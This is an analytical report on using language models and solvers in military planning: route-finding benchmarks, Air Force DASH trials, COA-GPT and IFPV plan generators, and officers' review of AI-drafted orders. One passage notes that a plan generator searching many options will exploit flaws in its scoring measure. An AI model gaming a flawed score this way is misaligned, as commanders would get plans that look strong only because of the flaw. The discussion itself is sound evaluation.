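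Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are far better at this. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) had each model solve the same few grid maps 100 times, drawing the path on the map and listing its coordinates. On the normal and hard maps, GPT-4o never succeeded, while GPT-5 succeeded every time. The test did not require the shortest route, and it used only one map per level of difficulty, so the 100% score rests on limited evidence. Still, the results show that some language models can plan a path. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and its successors are probably better.

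Two of the maps had unknown squares. On the first, a path around the unknown squares existed, and GPT-5 wrote in all 100 runs that it would treat them as impassable. On the second, the only way to the goal led through an unknown square. The model succeeded in 93 runs on this map. In 27 of those it reported that no path existed, so in the other 66 it must have assumed that an unknown square was passable. Han and colleagues accepted either assumption if the model followed it consistently, which is reasonable for a puzzle. For a brigade, the unknown square may be a bridge that nobody has inspected. A model that assumes the bridge is safe only when there is no other route makes that assumption when an officer most needs to know about it.

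Some of the seven failures on that map involved diagonal moves, which the instructions forbade. Newer models were also not always better. In a written fire-evacuation problem, Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the exit, while its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose it in only 67 of 100 runs and in most of the others went for some important documents. A unit that has tested one version of a model should therefore test the next one too.

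Planning a route over real ground is harder than over a grid of open and blocked squares, because some terrain is passable but slow. In *LLM-Advisor*, Xiao and Yamasaki (2025) gave GPT-4o descriptions of 1,000 maps whose terrain types varied in how hard they were to cross. Its routes were worse than those from the researchers' A* software on 792 maps and better on 208. The 208 are surprising because no route can beat A*'s when its estimate meets the condition above. The researchers' version evidently did not find the best route on those maps, and they mention that it made unnecessary detours. They presented this as an opening for a language model to suggest improvements, but fixing the solver would be simpler. A staff that buys route software should test it on maps whose best routes are known, because the guarantee applies to the A* algorithm, not to a faulty implementation of it.

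Planners often start from a picture of a map. *MapReason-OSM* (Venkatanarayanan and Isaac, 2026) tested seven models that accept images on 6,000 problems, using street maps of ten American downtowns. Software checked every answer against the road network behind each map, which was hidden from the models. The models read the maps well and managed simple routes, but they did badly when a task required comparing distances along the roads. One such task was to choose the location with the shortest total drive to several customers, which is much like choosing a fuel point for three battalions. Even the two most advanced models did little better than chance on it. The researchers had removed every problem in which the location nearest in a straight line was also the right answer, so a model that relied on straight-line distance would fail. Models also often changed their answers when the same markers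 appeared at a different zoom level.

### Checking a route that a model drew

Software can check that each leg of a planned route exists, that no leg crosses a closed road, and that the times add up. In *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, Shim and Wei (2026) built such checks into the planning. GPT-4 Turbo read a request in plain English, worked out a tour of several cities, and revised it if a check found a broken rule. For familiar problems, the plan was checked against mathematical conditions, and for new ones the model checked its own work. Over 800 runs, checking raised the share of valid plans from 85.6% to 95.4%, so about one plan in 22 still broke a rule.

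With more than 15 to 20 cities, most models began to skip cities, visit some twice or start from the wrong depot. The checks still caught these errors, so the user could see them, but the model could not reliably correct them. Shim and Wei suggest passing the final calculation to a conventional solver, and their examples support this. A round trip of ten cities has only 181,440 possible orders, so a program can measure them all and pick the shortest.

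Checking whether a route is the best one is much harder. A logistics officer can trace a route on a map and find nothing wrong with it, even though another road would save half an hour. To be sure, she would have to run the solver, which would make the model's route unnecessary.

Some researchers combine the two by having the model suggest places for the solver to search first. Alabbasi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 name waypoints for A* on networks of up to 2,000 points. This roughly halved the number of points that A* explored but made the routes slightly longer, because the added waypoints break the condition on the estimate. This is a poor trade for a brigade, because a solver can search 2,000 points in a fraction of a second, probably less time than the model takes to answer. When Xiao and Yamasaki tested a similar method, 62 of 1,000 searches failed, which they attribute to suggested waypoints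 that lay inside obstacles.

### The model writes the solver's inputs

In the other design, the model only fills in a form with the start, the destination, the deadline, the forbidden roads and the weights, and the solver computes the route.

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAP*, compared both designs on 1,000 requests for a day's errands in 27 cities. Each request named up to five kinds of stop, and some added a deadline or required one errand to come before another. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model they tested both ways:

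| | Model draws the route | Model writes the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errands completed | 53% | 94% |
| Length of route | 53.9 km | 29.5 km |
| Violations of opening hours | 22% | 0% |
| Violations of the required order | 2% | 0% |
| Overrun of the deadline | None | 0.25 hours |

The failures in the last row came from the model, which misread about 7% of the deadlines. The solver kept to every deadline it received. With GPT-4o writing the inputs, the system completed 96.0% of errands, almost as many as when the solver received perfect inputs (96.7%). However, only small models were tested at drawing routes themselves, so this design's advantage over a large current model may be much smaller.

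Large models also make mistakes when reading requests. GPT-4o got 98% of the deadlines right, while o1, a later OpenAI model designed to reason at length, got 90%. All the models did worse on preferences. Each request reflected hidden weights for quality and distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, which the model had to infer from the wording. Its estimates clustered at low, middle and high values, whatever the exact weight. Yuan and colleagues point out that "I am in a hurry" might mean anything from 0.7 to 0.9.

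The same difficulty affects w. Suppose 2nd Brigade's logistics officer types:

> Move sixty vehicles from the depot to Elm, with the last one in by 0200. Don't use any bridge rated under 50 tons. Stay off the valley road after midnight. We need to be quick, but I can't lose trucks.

The model has to turn each phrase into an input:

| Officer's words | Correct input | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| "Last one in by 0200" | First truck arrives by 0148 | First truck arrives at 0200, last at 0212 |
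| "No bridges under 50 tons" | Remove bridges with a limit below 50 tons | Bridges with no recorded limit stay in |
| "Stay off the valley road after midnight" | Close the road from 0000 | Close it all night, or only until 0000 |
| "Quick but I can't afford to lose trucks" | None; ask the officer | Pick a number for w |

The column takes route A if the model picks 7 and route B if it picks 13. Both numbers fit the officer's words, so the model should return both routes with their times and risks and let the officer or the commander choose. The officer can check the other three inputs in less than a minute, which is much faster than tracing a route leg by leg.

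Newer models with access to map tools still make many mistakes. *MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,100 spoken requests to Amap, a Chinese navigation service, to test agents that could call route, traffic and place-search tools. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed between 60% and 69% of them. They extracted every detail of the request correctly in roughly 89% to 97% of cases, so most failures came later, for example when an agent left out a necessary tool call. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result, completing 84% of the requests and passing 69%, so nearly one in five of its finished answers was wrong. These wrong answers are worse for a staff than the 16% of requests it never finished, because they look usable.

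These figures probably understate what such agents can do. The agents could not ask the user a question, they had only ten steps, and the tools returned recorded answers, so an unexpected but sensible query might fail. The requests also included questions about weather and traffic, so the figures do not measure routing alone. But the agents were weakest on routes with conditions, such as going by way of one square while avoiding a particular road, and nearly every military route request has conditions like these. An agent that chooses its own sequence of tool calls has more chances to drop a condition than a fixed program in which the model fills in a form and the solver always runs next.

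### Questions about a military map

The MilSCORE benchmark tests models on military maps and orders together. Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues built it from one unclassified training scenario, with 50 maps and more than 100 questions written by experts (*Mil-SCORE*, 2026). Two of the researchers, Goecks and Waytowich, also built COA-GPT. The questions cover where things are, how large they are, how they relate, and which locations and paths are best. Some describe missions that cannot succeed, to test whether the model identifies them as impossible.

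Questions come in three tiers. The first needs one fact from one source, the second needs several facts from one source, and the third combines sources, typically a map, a file of unit positions and the text of the order. An agent has to find the right files itself, open them and give a final answer, which GPT-5 then compares with the expert's. The researchers tried 60 of the questions, 20 from each tier:

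| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 12 | 15 | 35 (58%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 9 | 14 | 31 (52%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 (27%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 13 (22%) |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, came first, and the two leading models did best on the tier that should be hardest. The main reason for these strange scores is a limit of ten steps per question, which the researchers set to save money. Listing the files, opening the order, searching a spreadsheet and loading a map each take a step. GPT-4o went straight to the files, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent several steps describing what it intended to do, ran out, and got no credit. Its zero on the third tier therefore mostly reflects unfinished work and does not show that it misread the maps.

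The odd ranking of the tiers has a related explanation. Third-tier questions obviously required several files, so the agents opened them. First-tier questions looked easy, and the agents often answered from general knowledge without checking the map. An officer who asks an agent a simple question about an order may likewise get an answer that doesn't come from the order, so the answer should always cite the file and page.

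MilSCORE is not good evidence for ranking models or judging current ones. It used only 60 questions from one scenario, and the counts in its table are labelled as estimates. The paper's introduction and description of the experiment also list models that do not appear in the results. The researchers tried GPT-5 but left it out of the comparison because of technical limits on the preview version. The software also shrank each map to at most 1,024 pixels on its longer side, which could make small labels unreadable. Running the same questions on a current model, with 50 steps and full-size maps, would cost little and be much more informative.

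### Aircraft and sudden threats

All the examples so far assume that the situation does not change while the solver works. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a study by the research institute RAND, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) examined a case where it may change. They simulated a group of aircraft entering defended airspace and compared routes from optimization, the conventional approach, with routes from reinforcement learning. Neither method is generative AI, so the results don't show how well a language model would do.

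The learned routes were usually worse, which did not surprise Scholl and colleagues because optimization is designed for well-defined problems. The learning software was better at responding when the situation changed, for instance when an air defense unit appeared unexpectedly. It could offer a new flight plan in seconds, while the standard methods took minutes. The researchers recommend using it for an immediate response that operators review, then using the time gained to work out a better plan with the standard methods.

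A quick but inferior answer is harder to justify for trucks on a road network, because the solver can recalculate a route almost at once when a road closes. The delay comes from getting news of the closure to the staff and into the software, and neither learning software nor a language model that plans routes will shorten that delay by itself.

### What no solver can repair

The risk figures given to a solver are often little better than guesses. With w = 8, route A scores 124 and route B scores 136, so the solver chooses A, the lower score. If the real risk on A is 10% instead of 8%, A scores 140 and B is the better choice. The choice changes at 9.5%, only 1.5 percentage points above the estimate. No intelligence officer can estimate the chance of an ambush that precisely, so a staff that sees only "take route A" gets a false impression of certainty. Showing both routes and the risk at which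 the choice changes would give the staff a more accurate picture.

An unreported threat is worse, because the solver looks for the lowest total and so tends to pick roads whose risk the staff has underestimated. If nobody has patrolled a road, there are no reports of attacks on it, and someone may enter its risk as zero. The intelligence section should enter a cautious figure for roads that nobody has watched. An enemy with the same map and similar software can also work out the best route, which is a good reason not to send every convoy down it.

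Maps go out of date as well. A flood can wash away a ford overnight, and the road data will still show it as a ten-minute crossing until someone reports the damage. Maps also lack some facts entirely. Venkatanarayanan and Isaac had to invent parking prices and types of building entrances for their benchmark because OpenStreetMap, the public map they used, does not record them at scale. A brigade should expect gaps in the load limits of rural bridges too, and a recorded limit may date from the bridge's construction and not account for decades of rust or a recent explosion.

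A language model can help somewhat, for instance by searching last week's patrol reports for mentions of the bridge at Aldin, but it cannot find out how much weight the bridge will carry today if nobody has inspected it. The staff can use the solver to decide which bridges to inspect first. They run it twice, once with every uninspected bridge marked open and once with all of them marked closed. If the route is the same both times, the column can go without waiting for the engineers. If the routes differ, the staff should send the engineers to the uninspected bridges on the first route.

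## Should a model propose courses of action?

Software can fill in the details of a plan whose main idea is already settled, and in one Air Force trial the best tool made fewer errors than people working under stress. That trial did not test whether a generative model can devise the main idea of a ground brigade's plan, a job the officers at Fort Polk refused to give it. On present evidence, a model is more useful for adding options to a staff's list and finding weaknesses in the existing ones than for choosing among them.

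### The refusal at Fort Polk

Colonel Bell told reporters that large language models are no good for developing a course of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space," Breaking Defense reported. He wanted a skilled staff to develop it, though he thought AI could help test it before the battle.

The captains on his staff gave a different reason in their article for the Modern War Institute. In this step the headquarters decides which action will be decisive, where to mass its combat power and what the reserve is for. Those decisions depend partly on how much risk the commander will accept, which no document contains. So the plans officer built the concepts by hand, at the map, with the commander and the operations officer. The brigade also kept AI away from the commander's intent, permission to fire, accepting risk and signing orders. The captains say no regulation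 required this, but they regard these as the functions for which the Army commissions an officer.

Bell's reason might not apply to a better model, but the captains' reason would apply however well a model planned. Neither account reports a test. The plans officer did not ask the AI for a course of action during the rotation, so there are no AI plans to evaluate.

Bell's claim was fair for older models but is less certain now. GPT-5 found paths across small maps on which GPT-4o failed, but a scheme of maneuver requires much more than a path. For example, a tank company commander wants to know which fold in the ground will hide him from the far ridge, and written descriptions of terrain rarely include that.

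### The Air Force trials

Most of the evidence for machine-made plans comes from the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software developers work alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and build a tool for one of the managers' decisions. After the first sprint, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

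In DASH-2, in July 2025, the task was to pick the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Per plan, the software was

(10 ÷ 8 seconds) ÷ (3 ÷ 960 seconds) = 400

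times faster. But some of its plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. Despite the headline, the tool in this example invented nothing. It left out the weather, so the error was an omission. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

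The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more favorable. It reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. This is consistent with Claude's remarks if people also made many mistakes, but the Department gave no figure for people.

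Two companies' tools reportedly each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to review one tool's output from that hour. If a commander considers only three options per problem, generating 300 helps little unless the software can reliably put sound ones among the first three.

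### 97% against 48%

DASH-3, in September 2025, came closer to planning. Participants from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and protecting a Navy ship that was adrift. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), a release from an Air Force public affairs office, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid", while the AI tools took less than a minute and the best of them reached 97%.

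Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, gave most of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Unlike the best tools, people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the winning tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so that its software could process them.

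The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how experienced planners perform in their own field. It is closer to how a crew performs on a bad day with an unfamiliar problem, though that happens often in war.

The 97% needs a discount too, because it belongs to the best of six companies' tools, while the 48% describes people in general. Suppose that all six tools were equally good, with 85% of their plans valid in the long run, and that the Air Force scored 30 plans from each. Any one tool would have about a 4.8% chance of getting at least 29 right, which is 97%. The chance that at least one of the six would do so is

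1 − (1 − 0.048)^6 ≈ 0.26.

The figures of 85% and 30 are invented, since neither account gives the number of plans or the other tools' scores. This kind of luck could not explain the whole gap, because 85% is still far above 48%. But an officer who expects one bad plan in 33 will check less carefully than an officer who expects one in seven.

The DASH-3 simulation largely left out weather, and the organizers added its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. A tool that ignored cloud, like the one in Claude's example, may therefore have lost no points for it. The published figures also compare people alone with software alone. The Air Force wants people to use the software, but neither account reports how many valid plans people and software produced together.

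Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. He also pointed out that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to develop an executable plan. If software did every step correctly 97% of the time and nobody corrected mistakes along the way, the whole plan would be right with probability

0.97^13 ≈ 0.67.

In May 2026, the Air Force began linking the steps in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports a captain's statement that his team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data analysis was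 still under way. He described faster decisions and more options but did not mention error rates.

Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reported a further sprint in September that was a better test of planning. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the scenarios changed the rules of engagement midway and that Ohlund said the program was moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley again gives no error rates.

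### Were these tools generative models?

The Air Force has not said whether the tools used large language models. It did not name the companies, and its descriptions contain evidence for both answers. Henley writes that the DASH-3 developers designed their tools to minimize hallucinations, a risk "particularly when using large language models", and Ohlund said that his team saw none. This attention to hallucinations suggests that at least one team used a language model.

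On the other hand, a tool that weighs fuel, time, risk and routes together sounds like a solver, and so does one that returns 300 answers to a problem. Claude spoke of getting the right factors into "the algorithm", as people do when discussing conventional software. Henley describes the MASH tools as a mixture of artificial intelligence and automation. Some teams may have had a language model read the briefing and a solver do the rest, which would be a sensible design. Whatever the mixture was, the 97% figure can't be taken as the accuracy of the chatbots on GenAI.mil.

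### What COA-GPT was scored on

COA-GPT, which planned the river crossing in StarCraft II, was certainly generative, since it ran on GPT-4 Turbo. Its 16 friendly units, nine of them armor, had to destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective in the corner of the map. Each unit's command told it either to move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The game then awarded

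score = 10 × (C + E − B − L),

where C is the number of units that advanced over a bridge, E the number of enemy units destroyed, B the number of retreats back over a bridge, and L the number of friendly units lost.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. The best version, which had received human feedback, scored 3.4% below a human expert on average and beat earlier systems that had trained on more than 100,000 simulated battles. This was a good result, because the expert steered his units with a mouse throughout the game, while COA-GPT gave orders only at the start. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier systems. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because nobody could withdraw a unit in trouble once the game had started.

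The score gives no points for seizing the objective, although that was the mission. Suppose one plan gets all 16 units across, destroys all 17 enemy units and loses eight of its own, scoring 10 × (16 + 17 − 8) = 250. Another gets all 16 across, destroys ten enemy units, loses two of its own and takes the objective while the remaining enemy units still hold the bridges, scoring 10 × (16 + 10 − 2) = 240. Many commanders would prefer the second plan, which loses six fewer units.

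The enemy was also easy to plan against. COA-GPT had the position of every hostile unit. The game's built-in software moved the enemy ground units to fixed positions at the three main crossings, where they fired at anything within range, and flew the enemy aircraft on a fixed patrol route. Goecks and Waytowich themselves called this behavior simplistic and wanted an opponent with intentions of its own.

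A later test came closer to what an Army battalion needs. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) examined whether Palantir's commercial AI platform could automate the development of courses of action. They tuned a model on manuals and other military documents and tried it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It showed promise on some scenarios, but it misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent answers and handled graphics poorly. Poor handling of graphics is a serious weakness at this step because a battalion commander will usually look at the sketch of a course of action first. Inconsistency is less harmful while a staff is collecting ideas, but it undermines any claim that the model has found the best plan.

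### The objection from military theory

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Vincenzo Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, argues that scores like COA-GPT's repeat an old mistake. He draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who held that counting forces misses courage and the will to fight, that each side reacts to the other in ways neither can predict, and that much of the information in war is wrong. COA-GPT's score accounts for none of this, nor for what Clausewitz called friction, the accumulated effect of small failures such as a late column or a lost messenger.

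Gallitelli cites Vietnam, where Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and the counts were a poor guide to the enemy's determination. Only 2% of American commanders later considered the body count an effective measure. Gallitelli warns that a planner that earns points for each enemy destroyed may similarly overlook an envelopment that would make the enemy's position untenable with much less killing.

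He is right about COA-GPT, as the two plans above show. But much of the objection applies equally to human staffs, who compare force ratios that the Army itself considers subjective and war-game against an intelligence officer's guess about the enemy. Modern War Institute's *AI's Not to Reason Why* adds that any model of the world oversimplifies, and cites the failures of weather forecasting. Armies still use weather forecasts every day, and forecasters deal with their uncertainty by giving probabilities. Gallitelli, who objects mainly to letting one number decide, wants something similar for plans, with many simulations under uncertain information, a range of outcomes for each plan, and revisions as the battle develops.

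Officers in Vietnam had to lie to exploit the body count, but a program that generates thousands of plans and keeps the highest-scoring ones will exploit a bad measure without any dishonesty, because some plans score well only because of a flaw in the scoring. The more plans it tries, the more such flaws it will find.

### An enemy who reacts

The test can include the enemy's reaction, which is one part of the objection. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Zhengzhou University in China that does this for a simulated air raid. Bombers must destroy a command center inside a ring of air defenses, while fighters escort them and suppress the defenders' fire.

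A "Pathfinder" agent proposes routes that avoid the defenses, an "Analyst" agent estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time, and a "Planner" agent turns the routes into timed actions for every aircraft. Conventional software then checks the plan against fixed limits, such as ammunition, and sends violations back for repair. The plan is then run in a simulator against an opponent that is a small language model. Huang and colleagues trained this opponent on simulator records to predict where aircraft would fly next, with extra weight on the bombers, so it can move its defenses to meet them.

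Against this opponent, the system's plans succeeded 61% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 49%. In a separate test against a simpler opponent without the prediction model, the full system succeeded in 86% of runs, and a single model that wrote the whole plan in one go succeeded in 72%. Without the Pathfinder, the system succeeded in 65% of runs, which was worse than the single model. This fits the evidence on routes, where models also did better when something other than a single prompt worked out the path.

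The plans' success depended heavily on the opponent. Plans from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 did 4 to 12 percentage points worse against the trained opponent than against the simpler one. When GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, played the enemy, every set of plans did at least as well as against the simpler opponent, and usually much better. On the easier map, the success rate of Gemini's plans rose from 59% to 100%. The rates against GLM-5 are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests few runs, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a staff that uses an ordinary chatbot to play the enemy may be testing its plans against a weak opponent.

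Huang and colleagues also compared three rankings of seven plans. A language model ranked the plans from their descriptions, human experts ranked them, and the simulator ranked them by results. The language model put the best plan first but misjudged several others, including one that read well but whose forces flew into heavy fire in the simulation. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's except that they swapped the top two plans. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that simulation is necessary, but it supports asking experts at least as strongly, if any are available and the plans are few enough to read.

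A simulator also has assumptions of its own. In this one, the chance that a weapon hits an aircraft at distance d is

p = p0 × [α + (1 − α)(1 − d/R)],

where p0 is the chance at point-blank range, R is the weapon's maximum range and α is a constant that sets how much accuracy remains at that range. Take p0 as 50%. At the edge of the range, the chance of a hit is 10% if α is 0.2 and 40% if α is 0.8. A plan that slips the bombers along the edge of the defenses looks clever in the first case and reckless in the second. If someone has set α too low, a generator that keeps the highest-scoring plans will favor the edge. The simulator is also flat, and its battles last at most 20 seconds of simulated time, so Bell's question about three-dimensional ground does not arise. Nor does it score whether a plan is lawful.

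### A model as umpire

Military wargames are likely to use more AI. A senior Air Force official predicted on November 30, 2026, that it would transform them (Losey 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes how the Army's staff college has already used an agent, running on a GPT-4.1-class model, to umpire a wargame of two courses of action. The agent could consult doctrine, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities, and it decided the result of each turn.

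For the first course of action, the staff described every friendly action in detail. The results kept favoring the friendly side, and people had to correct them. For the second, the staff ran two agents side by side and gave one only the main effort and key tasks. Its results seemed far more realistic. According to the article, too much detail had constrained the model's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a long list of friendly actions, with little about the enemy, makes the model more likely to write that the friendly side succeeds. In either case, "realistic" meant that the outcomes matched the staff's expectations, which can be wrong.

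They were questionable in the third turn. Three friendly companies had to pin down more than five defending ones, and the agent left the friendly side with 75% of its strength and the enemy with 40%. The staff thought this absurdly optimistic. Asked to explain, the agent pointed to the artillery, attack aviation and close air support that the plan made fully available. The staff had been assuming, without saying so, that this support would have only a marginal effect. They ran the turn again with different assumptions:

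| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The article concludes that the agent's logic was sound, but the table shows only that the agent's answers moved in a sensible direction. It doesn't show that 75% was right, and repeated runs with the same inputs might have given 60% or 85%. The exchange was still worth having. Before a commander sends three companies against five, he needs to settle whether the air support will arrive and what it will achieve, and his staff had assumed an answer without noticing.

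### Options without a choice

The umpire helped by exposing an assumption, as the executive officer's awkward questions were meant to do at Fort Polk. A silly option, like a foolish question, does little harm if someone can discard it quickly. This is the best reply to Gallitelli, and he accepts part of it. He notes that a staff normally has time to consider two or three courses of action, while a system like COA-GPT can offer dozens, with different maneuvers and risks.

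Dozens of candidate courses of action are too many to war-game. Under the Army's planning times, war-gaming ten would take 2nd Brigade at Aldin 20 to 25 hours, and it has 16 for the entire process. Generating candidates faster helps only if the list is then shortened. A simulation can do some of the shortening. Yilmaz, Meyer zu Drewer and Moore, from the simulation company CAE and the British defense laboratory Dstl, connected a language-model assistant to a simulator for this kind of analysis. An experienced officer can also shorten the list by reading the candidates' titles, since most of the ten will probably be variations on the same two ideas.

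War on the Rocks reported that, in the Marine staff college's exercises, models were most useful while planners were still collecting ideas. A staff that wants unusual options from a model should therefore ask for them before it starts ruling options out.

The staff should probably write down its own ideas before asking a model for courses of action. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3 and began as a skeptic, called some of the tools' plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. But the starting point of a plan usually contains its main decision. If the model's draft for Aldin begins with a rush on the bridge, the officers may spend their time improving the rush and never consider the ford. If they have already sketched both crossings, they can ask the model for a third, or have it play the enemy commander and describe how he would defeat each one.

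### Why the results conflict

Bell and the Air Force use the same term for different jobs:

| Case | Settled beforehand | Left to the planner | How anyone judged the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | The target | Which weapon to use | Whether the match would work |
| DASH-3 | A specific problem, such as a damaged air base | Aircraft, supporting forces, routes and timing | Viable and tactically valid |
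| COA-GPT | The objective, all units and their positions | One command per unit | Bridges crossed and units destroyed or lost |
| IFPV | The target, the aircraft and the defenses | Routes, timing and tasks for each aircraft | Whether the target was destroyed, and at what cost |
| Fort Polk | The division's mission and the brigade's units | The decisive action, the reserve, where to mass | The commander's judgment, then a battle against Geronimo |

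In the description of MASH, the tool that generates courses of action receives a list of actions already matched with the means to carry them out, and adds the support each one needs, such as refueling or jamming. Scholl and colleagues define mission planning similarly, as assigning assets to targets that already have priorities and routing the assets there. A brigade staff has to do this too, but only after it has decided what the battle is meant to achieve.

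The information also takes a different form. The facts that mattered in DASH-3, such as weapon types and hit probabilities, came as numbers in a spreadsheet, which software handles well. The facts that matter to a brigade include the shape of a hillside and what the commander said while pointing at it. Bell's objection therefore seems to count less against the Air Force, even though aircraft move in three dimensions and tanks in little more than two.

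"Valid" is also a lower standard than "good". Both plans for Aldin, the rush and the ford, could be feasible and tactically sound, so a tool that proposed either would score 100%. The commander would still have to choose between them, and he might lose a battalion if he chose the wrong one.

The human baselines also differed. DASH-3 measured its tools against participants working on unfamiliar problems under severe time pressure. Bell compared a language model with a trained staff that had half a day, its own map and a commander in the room. Quite possibly, the best DASH-3 tool would have beaten the first group but lost to the second.

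A fair test would give the same real brigade planning problem to a staff working alone, a staff with a model, and a model by itself. Officers from Geronimo, the opposing force at Fort Polk, would be suitable judges. They could read the plans without knowing who or what had produced them and say which one they would least like to fight against.

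## Do officers catch the errors that models make?

Nobody has published how many errors officers catch in planning documents that a generative model drafted. In studies of other documents, reviewers caught between a quarter and about nine tenths of the errors. Even if officers catch nine tenths, a long order will often go out with a mistake in it.

Nearly every proposal for using models in planning relies on human review. Gallitelli calls human judgment indispensable, Scale AI promises human oversight of its agents, and the captains at Fort Polk credited their section chiefs with catching the false phase lines and wrong timings. This reliance is understandable, because any sentence a language model writes may be wrong, software can catch only the errors it can check against a list, and a commander is responsible for the order he signs. The reviewer must find false statements, notice what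 the draft lacks, and finish before the order is due.

### The chance that an error survives

Suppose a draft has n checkable items, such as names, times and tasks. Each is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer catches each error with probability d. A given item is then wrong and gets past him with probability p(1 − d), so the chance that at least one error survives is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n.

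With 200 items and 2% of them wrong, the draft contains four errors on average:

| Share of errors caught (d) | Errors left on average | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 98% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 94% |
| 50% | 2 | 87% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 4% |

Even if a reviewer caught 90% of errors, one order in three would still go out with a mistake. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, since the formula counts a misspelled quarry name the same as a misplaced phase line.

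The 2% is invented and may be too low. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences in AI-written summaries of medical visits. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. If a draft order had errors at the combined rate of about 5%, a reviewer who caught 90% of them would still miss at least one 63% of the time.

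The formula also assumes that errors and misses are independent, so that one doesn't make the next more likely, but real misses cluster. An officer who checks nine orders out of ten perfectly and signs the tenth unread catches 90% of errors on average. Only about 10% of his orders go out with an error, rather than the 33% the formula gives, but the unread order goes out with all four of its mistakes.

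Independence matters even more when a second officer checks the draft. If each officer catches 90% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 99%, and the chance that at least one error survives falls from 33% to 4%. Suppose instead that there are 5% of errors neither officer would catch, for example because both assume the Aldin bridge will carry a tank. Each still catches 90% overall, but together they catch only about 95%, and the chance that at least one error survives is 19%. Adding a third officer who makes the same assumption lowers it only to 18%.

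AI reviewers' shared blind spots are well documented. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

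### How much do reviewers catch?

Human experts can do worse than Litvak's systems. In controlled trials summarized in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, scientists reviewing a manuscript found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted, and training them helped little.

Doctors checking drafted notes seem to do much better. *For the record*, a review of studies on software that drafts medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a reduction of roughly nine in ten, whether the percentages count errors or notes containing errors. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

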